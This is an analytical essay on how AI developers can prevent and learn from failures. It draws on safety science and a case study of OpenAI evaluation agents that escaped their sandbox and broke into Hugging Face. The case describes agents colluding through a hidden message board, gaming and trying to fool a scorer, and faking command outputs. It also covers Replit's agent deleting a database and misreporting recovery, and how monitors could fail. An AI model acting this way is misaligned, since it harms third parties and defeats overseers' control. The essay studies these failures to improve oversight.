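# How AI developers and regulators can learn from failures and survive them

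## Preventing failures and adapting to them

Safety management aims to keep a technology from doing harm, and to limit the harm when that fails. Prevention covers the measures that stop a foreseen failure from happening, such as locking a door against burglars. Adaptation is the capacity to cope with a failure nobody foresaw, to recover from it and to change because of it. Fire drills build some of this capacity, because people who have practised leaving a building get out faster when a fire breaks out, wherever it starts.

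AI developers and regulators need to both prevent failures and adapt to them. Most of the thinking about how to divide effort between the two comes from older fields, such as nuclear power, spaceflight and hospitals, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much prevention can achieve.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Lodge's *The Public Management of Risk* describes a near miss from July 2007, when floods in England stopped two centimetres short of a critical electricity substation. If the water had reached it, the immediate response would have been to evacuate up to 1.5 million people. A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps that lead to a much worse failure. One event can be both an incident and a precursor.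 For example, a program that gets out of its sealed test environment has broken a limit and taken the first step of an attack, even if it then does nothing harmful.

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, running commands, browsing the web or writing code without a person approving each action. Developers study agents, and the models inside them, through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

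### The price of prevention

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument against relying too heavily on prevention. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, gives a short version of it, written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The letter responds to critics who saw the accident as proof that society had removed too little risk. Wildavsky replied that people ordinarily learn by trial and error, but the critics wanted to allow trials only where somebody could guarantee in advance that no error would follow. Nobody can know how a new thing will turn out before trying it, so that standard rules out anything new, and he thought it would have ruled out the steam engine.

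He argues that first models are rarely reliable, and that pioneers suffer from defects that are corrected for later generations. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay in place. He also argues that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have, and that guarding against all of them costs so much that small producers drop out. The few large organisations that remain all protect themselves in the same way. If the unexpected happens anyway, they all respond in the same way, which is likely to be late and wrong, and they have already spent the resources they would need to recover.

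In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned this into a general theory. He contrasts prevention, which he calls "anticipation", with resilience, or "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape", and judges resilience the better strategy in most cases. Some of his support comes from an ecological finding, recounted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, that populations in stable, benign environments keep steadier numbers but cope badly with climatic extremes.

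In the 1979 letter, he concedes that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he would still guard against the most likely and the most dangerous evils. The choice also depends on how much we trust later generations, because the more we expect them to choose wisely, the less we have to decide for them now. In the extreme case, according to Wildavsky and Weiner's *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), institutions or surroundings are so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and people have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

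Wildavsky admitted that the principles for balancing prevention and adaptation were far from obvious, and the letter gives no rule for doing so. His argument is strongest where errors are small and frequent and people survive to correct them. It gives little reassurance about failures that allow no recovery, which call for prevention under his own conditions.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

Wildavsky doubted that complete prevention was worth what it would require. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who also studied Three Mile Island, doubted that it was even possible in certain systems. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, explains the reasoning, now called normal accident theory, which is based on two properties of such systems.

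In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can improvise, and the system needs central control. In a system with complex interactions, separate small failures combine in unexpected ways. That system needs decentralised control, since the people closest to the trouble have the best chance of understanding it. An organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at the same time, so Perrow concluded that nobody can safely run a system that is both tightly coupled and complex in the long run. He called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that they are inevitable, though they may still be rare. AI agents that act at machine speed across many connected systems may be both tightly coupled and complex, although Perrow's theory predates them by decades.

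A group of researchers at Berkeley responded to him with field studies of organisations that had few accidents where many would be expected, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. According to Haavik, such organisations escape the paradox by setting the premises for decisions centrally, so that staff on the spot can make the decisions themselves. In a crisis they shift from central to local control and back. They also rely on redundancy, so that if one component or operator fails, another takes over.

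Perrow's side distrusts redundancy, because a backup may share the weakness of the thing it backs up. The space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup to the first. Cold weather impaired both, and both failed on the day of the launch. Two AI monitors built on the same model could also fail together because they share its weaknesses.

Evidence has not settled the dispute, partly because each camp can cite the same facts. When someone mishandles a nuclear weapon and it doesn't detonate, one camp can credit luck and the other can credit the safeguards. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also question how far the high-reliability findings apply to complex, high-risk systems. Adaptation matters whichever camp is right. Perrow holds that accidents will happen, and his critics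 list a "commitment to resilience" among the things that help organisations avoid them.

### Why robust systems fail suddenly

The word "resilience" has several meanings, and people who plan for one may believe they have planned for all of them. David Woods of Ohio State University helped found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when events go beyond their plans. Woods (2015) sorted the uses of the word into four groups, which the example of a city on a river can illustrate.

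- Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. The city pumps out the water and reopens.
- Robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances. The city builds a higher flood wall.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes past that range. Water tops the wall, and the city turns schools into shelters, borrows boats and reassigns its crews.
- Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over the long run. The city goes on revising its defences and plans for decades, as the river and the population change.

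Robustness can mislead, as the flood wall shows, because the wall works perfectly up to its height and then hardly at all. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) explains that every system has finite resources, and so has a boundary beyond which its usual responses stop working. Brittleness is a rapid collapse of performance at that boundary. The system becomes saturated before it collapses, which means that current demands use up its capacity to adapt and leave none for the next demand. Outsiders tend to miss the approaching limit because staff make up for the shortfall without drawing attention to it. Managers who see only smooth output may then cut the spare capacity it depends on.

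An outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 followed this pattern, according to *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the software-reliability blog Surfing Complexity. Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads a file of features that help it tell bots from people. Engineers had capped the file at 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When a faulty file exceeded the cap, the software, which was meant to protect customers, crashed instead of slowing down or falling back on an older file. The failure was also hard to diagnose because the service kept recovering and failing again, and the company's status page happened to go down at the same time, which led responders to suspect an attack.

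Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had suffered a longer outage the month before. According to the same blog's notes on that event, automatic health checks, which normally take broken servers out of service, began to remove healthy ones. The results alternated between pass and fail, which put more load on the checking system, slowed it further and took out more capacity. Engineers had no written procedure for this, so they improvised. At one point they switched off the automatic failover, which ended the connection errors. Full recovery took more than twelve and a half hours after they repaired the original fault.

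Woods names three ways the capacity to stretch breaks down. The first is decompensation, in which problems cascade faster than the organisation can respond. The AWS outage partly fits this pattern. The second is working at cross-purposes, in which groups meet their own goals but make other groups' goals harder to reach. The third is getting stuck in outdated approaches, in which the organisation explains away growing evidence that the world has changed.

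### Four abilities and two ideas of safety

Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, and credits the point to Erik Hollnagel, the field's other leading founder. An auditor therefore needs to check for it more than once. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, divides resilience into four abilities, each with questions that an assessor can put to an organisation.

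- **Respond.** The organisation knows what to do, and when, and has the means to do it. For how many kinds of event is it ready, how fast can it act, and for how long can it keep going? During a blackout in London in August 2003, Lodge reports, hospitals lost power although they owned emergency generators, because nobody had stored the diesel.
- **Monitor.** It watches its own performance and its surroundings for signs of trouble in the near term. How did it choose its indicators, and how does it know that they are valid?
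- **Anticipate.** It considers developments further off, such as new technology or new laws. How many years ahead does it look?
- **Learn.** It changes what it does because of experience. Does it study successes as well as failures, and does it do so all the time or only after something has happened?

Hollnagel uses "anticipation" to mean looking ahead, which serves both prevention and adaptation, whereas Wildavsky used it to mean stopping foreseen harms. Hollnagel does not prescribe a fixed balance among the abilities; a fire brigade, for example, needs to respond more than it needs to forecast. But he observes that every organisation puts some effort into responding, while very few put serious effort into anticipating.

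Hollnagel writes that people learn well when opportunities come often, when events resemble one another, and when somebody can confirm that the lesson was learned. Severe AI failures are rare so far, and the systems change within months, so the next failure may not look much like the last. Near misses and precursors are therefore more valuable, because there are more of them. Hollnagel also warns against confusing learning with filling a database, since probably nobody has learned anything if behaviour has not changed.

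An assessor using these questions rates how an organisation normally works and leaves its recent accidents out of the score. This approach reflects a broader view of safety, which *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on healthcare, calls Safety-II. Under the usual view, Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view look for whatever failed, find the cause, and remove it or put a barrier in front of it. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, they study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right.

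They think those cases deserve study because work rarely goes the way the manual describes. Some publicly funded health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force, and a ward that tried to follow all of them all the time would be unable to function. Staff adjust to the patient, the hour and the equipment they have. These adjustments usually produce good care, but occasionally several of them combine badly and somebody gets hurt. Because the same adjustments lead to both success and failure, an investigator should ask how the job normally goes right before asking why it went wrong this time.

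### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, co-edited the 2006 book that launched resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, but she rejects the contrast almost entirely. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I a straw man that resembles nothing she has seen in forty years of safety engineering. She says she has never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything. Engineers call what they miss "unknown unknowns", and they would not need risk assessment if they thought they had foreseen every risk. In a later paper on healthcare, Leveson extends Hollnagel's comparison table with a description of what safety engineers do. Some of the rows read roughly as follows.

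| | Safety-I, in Hollnagel's description | Safety-II, in Hollnagel's description | Standard safety engineering, in Leveson's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable |
| Timing | React to events and unacceptable risks | Keep trying to anticipate events | Prevent hazards first; also learn from accidents and audits |
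| People | Mostly a liability | A source of flexibility | Flexible and resourceful when hazards occur |
| Investigation | Find the causes | Understand how things usually go right | Find the chain of events and the root cause |

Leveson seems to be right about the history. The white paper attributes to older safety thinking the assumption that designers had foreseen every contingency, but it cites nobody who held it. Haavik notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II camp uses the label Safety-I. But the last row of the table supports Hollnagel on one point. Leveson herself says that standard practice looks for a linear chain of events and a root cause, and she wants to replace that habit too.

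Leveson's more damaging objection is to counting what goes right, because an organisation can succeed more often and also fail more often. Her example is a chemical plant that meets its production quota more often and releases more toxic waste in the same year. Hollnagel had argued in 2010 that nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, so more successes must mean fewer failures. That inference works only when success and failure are the two possible results of a single event, and in most organisations they are not. An AI agent could likewise finish more of its tasks while breaking more of its limits.

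She adds that studying success also carries a danger. After a long run without losses, people believe the risk has fallen, although it may be unchanged. They then become less careful, which increases the risk.

Hollnagel and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their white paper describes the two views as complementary, keeps most existing methods, and grants that most adverse events are simple enough for those methods. Leveson finds this concession maddening because, as she reads it, Hollnagel's 2014 book spends 200 pages tearing down current practice and then recommends that everyone continue it. Resilience engineers give a better reply when they argue that every design is incomplete, so the people who operate a system must fill the gaps. According to *safe by design* (2020), another post on Surfing Complexity, Leveson thinks depending on human adaptation is dangerous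 because it means the designers have not controlled the hazards, while resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Leveson also asks designers to leave people room to be flexible and to handle unexpected events. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, contrasts "centralized control" with "guided adaptability", a more careful phrase than "things going right". The AWS outage supports both sides. Engineers had to improvise because nobody had foreseen the failure, and their improvisation worked because somebody had already built a switch to turn the automation off. Neither camp says much about how to divide effort between known and unknown hazards. Aven (2021), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, points out that the literature on both ideas, and on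 Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, deals with risk only to a limited degree.

### Repairing the fault or the assumption

Both camps want organisations to learn from failure, which can involve more than fixing what went wrong. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error without changing their goals or assumptions. He compared this to a thermostat, which turns on the heat whenever the room falls below the set temperature. In double-loop learning, people also question those goals and assumptions, such as whether the thermostat's setting was right and why they chose it.

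Raising Cloudflare's cap above 200 features would be single-loop learning, while asking why one bad file could crash a service that so many others depend on would be double-loop learning. Amazon announced a limit on how much capacity its health checks can remove at once. The Surfing Complexity post says this may be a good fix, but notes that it adds more automation to a system whose automation had made the outage worse. The post also says that Amazon's account does not make clear whether the company had prepared for other kinds of failure.

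Double-loop learning is harder because the assumption it questions is often the one that lets production continue. Woods gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an example of getting stuck in outdated approaches. The indicators showed that the system was operating well outside its boundaries, but the organisation, under pressure to keep to its plans, discounted them.

Many faults only need to be fixed. A wrong setting may have no deeper cause, and examining assumptions after every small error would use up the time staff need for serious ones. When a failure is serious, readers of the investigation report can check whether any of its recommendations would also help against a failure that looks different.

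## A worked case: the warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to OpenAI's customers.

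OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the break-in. The dates below, and most of what outsiders know about those occasions, come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, so the company is the main source on its own mistakes. Artifactory is the internal store from which the agents could fetch software packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
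|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an unexpected file to Artifactory | 82 before |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there for other agents, and a message board begins | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this date an internal team sees some of this and some of the board activity | 46 before |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 14 before |
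| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails; responders find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it | 7 to 5 before |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and start a new message board | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents did it | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | 8 after |
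| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 after |

### What staff saw in May and June

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the April file at the time, and on its own it would have meant little. The message board began during a training run, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Two weeks later, some of them used information from the board to reach the internet. That same day, agents in an unrelated run used other people's access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

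Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. The training runs continued. OpenAI does not say in its report which team this was, what it concluded or whom it told. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. It is more accurate to say that one team knew, because the people who led the security response in early July were unaware of the board.

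Halting the runs would have delayed training on several new research models, but passing the observation to the security team would have taken little more than an email. Letting the runs continue may also have made the later failure more likely. The runs used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so strengthens whatever behaviour produced them. OpenAI found afterwards that agents had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during a run that helped produce the research model. That model had trained during the weeks when the board and the unauthorised internet access existed.

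The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, since responders found the evidence only on 5 July.

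OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the scan as a sign that the test was working. Stopping would have delayed the results, but probably not by much. When OpenAI paused a number of evaluations a week later to deal with the Artifactory failure, the pause lasted about two days.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures in response.

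OpenAI already had software that could have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, explains that the company monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's later safety monitoring at 20% during development. Extending monitoring to these evaluations would have required executives to accept a known loss of time and computing to prevent a harm that had not yet happened.

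### The July repair

Late on 4 July, Artifactory stopped working because the agents' traffic had overloaded it. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account, altered settings and other evidence that agents had taken control of the system. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they also removed a login that the agents had shared, blocked the weakness that had given the agents control, reported it to the software's maker and brought a rebuilt copy of the system online. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July.

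The software repair was fast, and the specific fix appears to have held. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt system came online, agents reached the internet by another route. They had a new message board by 16:01 that day. On 6 July, about twelve hours after the rebuild, the new system had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The rejections showed that the block worked, but also that something was still trying to get out, a hint that the agents had not changed. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked at the rejections before the restart.

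The repair rebuilt the package store but did not change the tasks or the model, so the agents still had the same reasons to break out. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so when it could not solve a task it kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. In Argyris's terms, the repair was single-loop learning, because the responders kept the assumption that an agent would stop at a barrier.

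The responders did not have all the information the company had. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders" responsible for the July response. Yet a team had seen board activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier. The rebuild then wiped it from the live system. The preserved storage presumably still held many of the messages, and reading them would have taken some staff time.

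OpenAI could also have restarted with a small trial. Instead, researchers launched several large experiments with tens of thousands of agents in all, some of which ran for days. Agents were back on the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest run that outside investigators later examined. A one-day trial, with someone watching the network traffic and reading what the agents wrote, might have revealed the problem, and would have delayed the full evaluation by about a day.

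That delay looks small beside what followed. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons included the break-in and the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that by late August OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

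The restart also meant that far more agents could join the new board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning from the week after the restart, on terms agreed with OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

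The agents had little to gain from the break-in. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not include that check, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. By 10 July, the day before the break-in, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer, and anyone reading it would have found a large, organised effort to cheat.

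### Nine days to make the connection

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained internal credentials from a Hugging Face server. Over the next two days the agents spread through several of the company's systems. OpenAI's staff made no decisions about the attack while it was happening because none of them knew about it. Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July.

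The attack had weakened more than a day before that. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, though it suspects some outside process ended their runs. The damage might have been greater if the agents had continued, so chance may have helped limit it.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed the break-in on an autonomous system of AI agents that appeared to use software made for security research. It did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

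By then various people at OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet in May, and that agents in a security evaluation had taken over an internal system in early July. Somebody who knew both facts and read the disclosure might have searched OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face. The search would have taken staff away from other work, but they could have traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents two or three days earlier. This step was less obvious then than it seems now, because many organisations run AI agents for security research.

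The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a little over eight days after the first credentials leaked. It concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

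On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced after the intrusion. One of OpenAI's server names also appeared in Hugging Face's records, so Hugging Face might soon have identified the source itself. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

OpenAI opened a security incident 40 days after the sighting in late May and began shutting the evaluation down 54 days after it. Those steps came 8 and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did the start of the break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its own alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

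The public waited longer to learn what had happened earlier. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described how the agents had got out and attacked Hugging Face but did not mention the signals from May and June (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The full report came out 36 days after the announcement.

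OpenAI's view of the failure also changed over the summer. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that collects its findings, that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, much as the July repair had treated the Artifactory compromise as a weakness in software. It later saw the break-in as a case of misalignment, in which models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend.

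### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the text in which they reason before they act. Software reads this text along with the models' actions and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI claims that if its current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By November the system covered every internal use of models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

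The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some described the attack as unauthorised in their own reasoning and then carried on. But OpenAI reached its conclusion by looking back at a case it already understood. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had improved the monitor to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and it does not make clear whether the monitor behind the claim had the same improvements. If it did, the result shows that the monitor can recognise this incident, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

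"More than a day" is also not much warning. The agents had returned to the internet more than three days before the breach, so a page could have arrived two days after their escape and still satisfied the claim. But staff might not have acted on an earlier page. They investigated an alert on 27 June, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for stopping runs, and an earlier page will help only if staff follow them.

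A proper test would keep the monitor's settings unchanged and run it on recordings that nobody had used to improve it. Testers would count how many serious events it caught, how early it caught them and how often it paged someone when nothing was wrong. They would also stage violations that the monitor's builders did not know about, because counting alerts does not show what the monitor missed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour such monitoring misses in open-ended real use. The testers would also send real and staged alerts to on-call staff, without saying which were which, and record whether the staff stopped the run.

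The test should include agents that tamper with the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had faked the results of some of their own commands. The examples were small experiments aimed at the scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but METR reports altered output in the records OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but anyone relying on the monitor would need to know which logs it reads.

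### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once we know it happened. A timeline like the one above encourages it. The investigators worked backwards from the break-in, picking out the events that led to it. They left out the alerts that led nowhere, which staff were handling in the same weeks. The people on call on 27 June had to judge one alert among those others, without knowing what would happen in July.

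To judge their decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts were harmless. Suppose that stopping an evaluation delays it by two days. If one such alert in five comes before a serious failure, stopping every time adds ten days of delay for each failure avoided. That seems a small delay for a company that later paused training for two weeks, even before counting the harm to Hugging Face. If only one alert in 500 comes before a serious failure, the delay rises to 1,000 days, and a sensible company would first look for a better way to sort its alerts. The two-day delay and both alert rates are invented, because neither OpenAI nor METR gives the real figures in its report, and nobody else seems to have published them.

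Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the risk, lacked the authority to stop the run or followed a rule to let such tests continue. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the early response. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

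Some of the missed warnings are more excusable than others. Nobody could reasonably have stopped work over the single file in April. The scan on 27 June was ambiguous because it happened during a test of hacking ability, although the message board behind it was not part of the test. The response to the sighting in May is harder to excuse. Agents had already reached the internet against OpenAI's restrictions, which was an incident in its own right, so nobody had to predict anything to see the problem.

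The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI resumed the same kind of evaluation two days after the responders learned that agents had seized control of an internal system. Even if the agents had never broken into Hugging Face, that seizure would have been a reason to examine their behaviour before restarting.

OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing figures from its own records: how many security alerts its staff traced to evaluations in the first half of 2026, how many of those evaluations they stopped, and how many of the alerts turned out to be harmless.

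## Which failures can be learned from, and which must never happen

People can learn from a failure only if they can still act differently next time. A failure is unrecoverable if those affected can no longer correct the mistake. A designer's first task is to identify which possible failures are unrecoverable, because those warrant prevention even when it requires large sacrifices. Most others can be handled with a less demanding mix of prevention and adaptation.

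Four questions help with the sorting.

- Can anyone reverse the harm? A bank can refund a mistaken charge, but nobody can take back a secret once it is out.
- How far can the harm spread before anyone notices it?
- Can the people affected still act? McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that control requires someone able to notice serious trouble, object to the decision, halt the system and undo the result. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act.
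- Do copies of the system fail together? A thousand clerks make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same one.

Rough answers for four cases might look like this.

| Failure | Can anyone reverse it? | Spread before anyone notices | Can people still act? | Do copies fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Usually | Everyone who asks the same question | Yes | Yes |
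| An agent deletes a customer's data | Only with a separate backup | One customer, or many if their agents share the flaw | Yes | Possibly |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Not once people die | Possibly worldwide | Yes, but perhaps too late for many | Yes, if the safeguards share a weakness |
| Developers lose control of a model | Only while they can still shut it down | Very far, if the model hides what it does | Perhaps not | Probably |

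New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, attributes this to inadequate testing. Every business that asked the same question could have received the same bad advice, but businesses could check the rules elsewhere and the city could correct the software. A wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. Doctors and developers could still correct the mistake before it reached the next patient, so society could recover from the failure even though the victim could not.

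The harm from deleted data depends on how people prepared for it. In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. People can learn from a failure like this if there is a backup the agent cannot touch, but the same error could close a business if the agent can delete the backup too.

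Help with making a pathogen is harder to classify because the model's answer is only one step. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Each of these gives somebody a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. But the advice itself is getting better and harder to withhold. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, reports that AI systems have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Societies have recovered from terrible epidemics, so most outbreaks would leave people able to act, but relying on learning from this failure would still be reckless because the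 first one could kill millions of people.

The term "loss of control" covers events of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies them by how badly they affect people and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It names three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered warning levels instead. The signs at level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and by level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

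The Hugging Face break-in was recoverable, although three of the four questions have worrying answers. Hugging Face could replace its credentials but could not get back the copies of its code. The attack lasted two days and involved hundreds of agents, but people at both companies could still act. The break-in showed some signs of level 4 but was well short of level 5.

The ability to act matters most, so a designer should not simply add up the answers to get a score. Harm that spreads widely or hits every copy at once is dangerous mainly because it can leave nobody able to respond. The answers also change over time. McKee argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", so a designer should repeat the test whenever an agent gains a new permission, such as access to the backups.

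### The argument that there is no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for such risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Wildavsky had already made an exception for such errors. Bostrom added that our institutions and habits grew out of dangers that people survived, so they may be poor guides to existential risks.

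Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try" at alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. His argument has roughly five steps.

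1. Somebody will build an AI system capable enough to overpower everyone who might stop it.
2. If that system has goals its makers did not intend, it will resist correction and win, so nobody gets another try.
3. Developers cannot safely let such a system fail in order to study the failure, so they have to work out their methods on weaker systems.
4. Those methods will not carry over, because some of the worst problems appear only in strong systems and because many things change at once as systems improve.
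5. New methods rarely work the first time people rely on them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the last step with the history of neural networks. For decades, most researchers built them with a mathematical function called the sigmoid, before discovering and adopting a better one, the ReLU. He expects developers to make the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids. He still thinks that people could solve alignment with 100 years and "unlimited retries".

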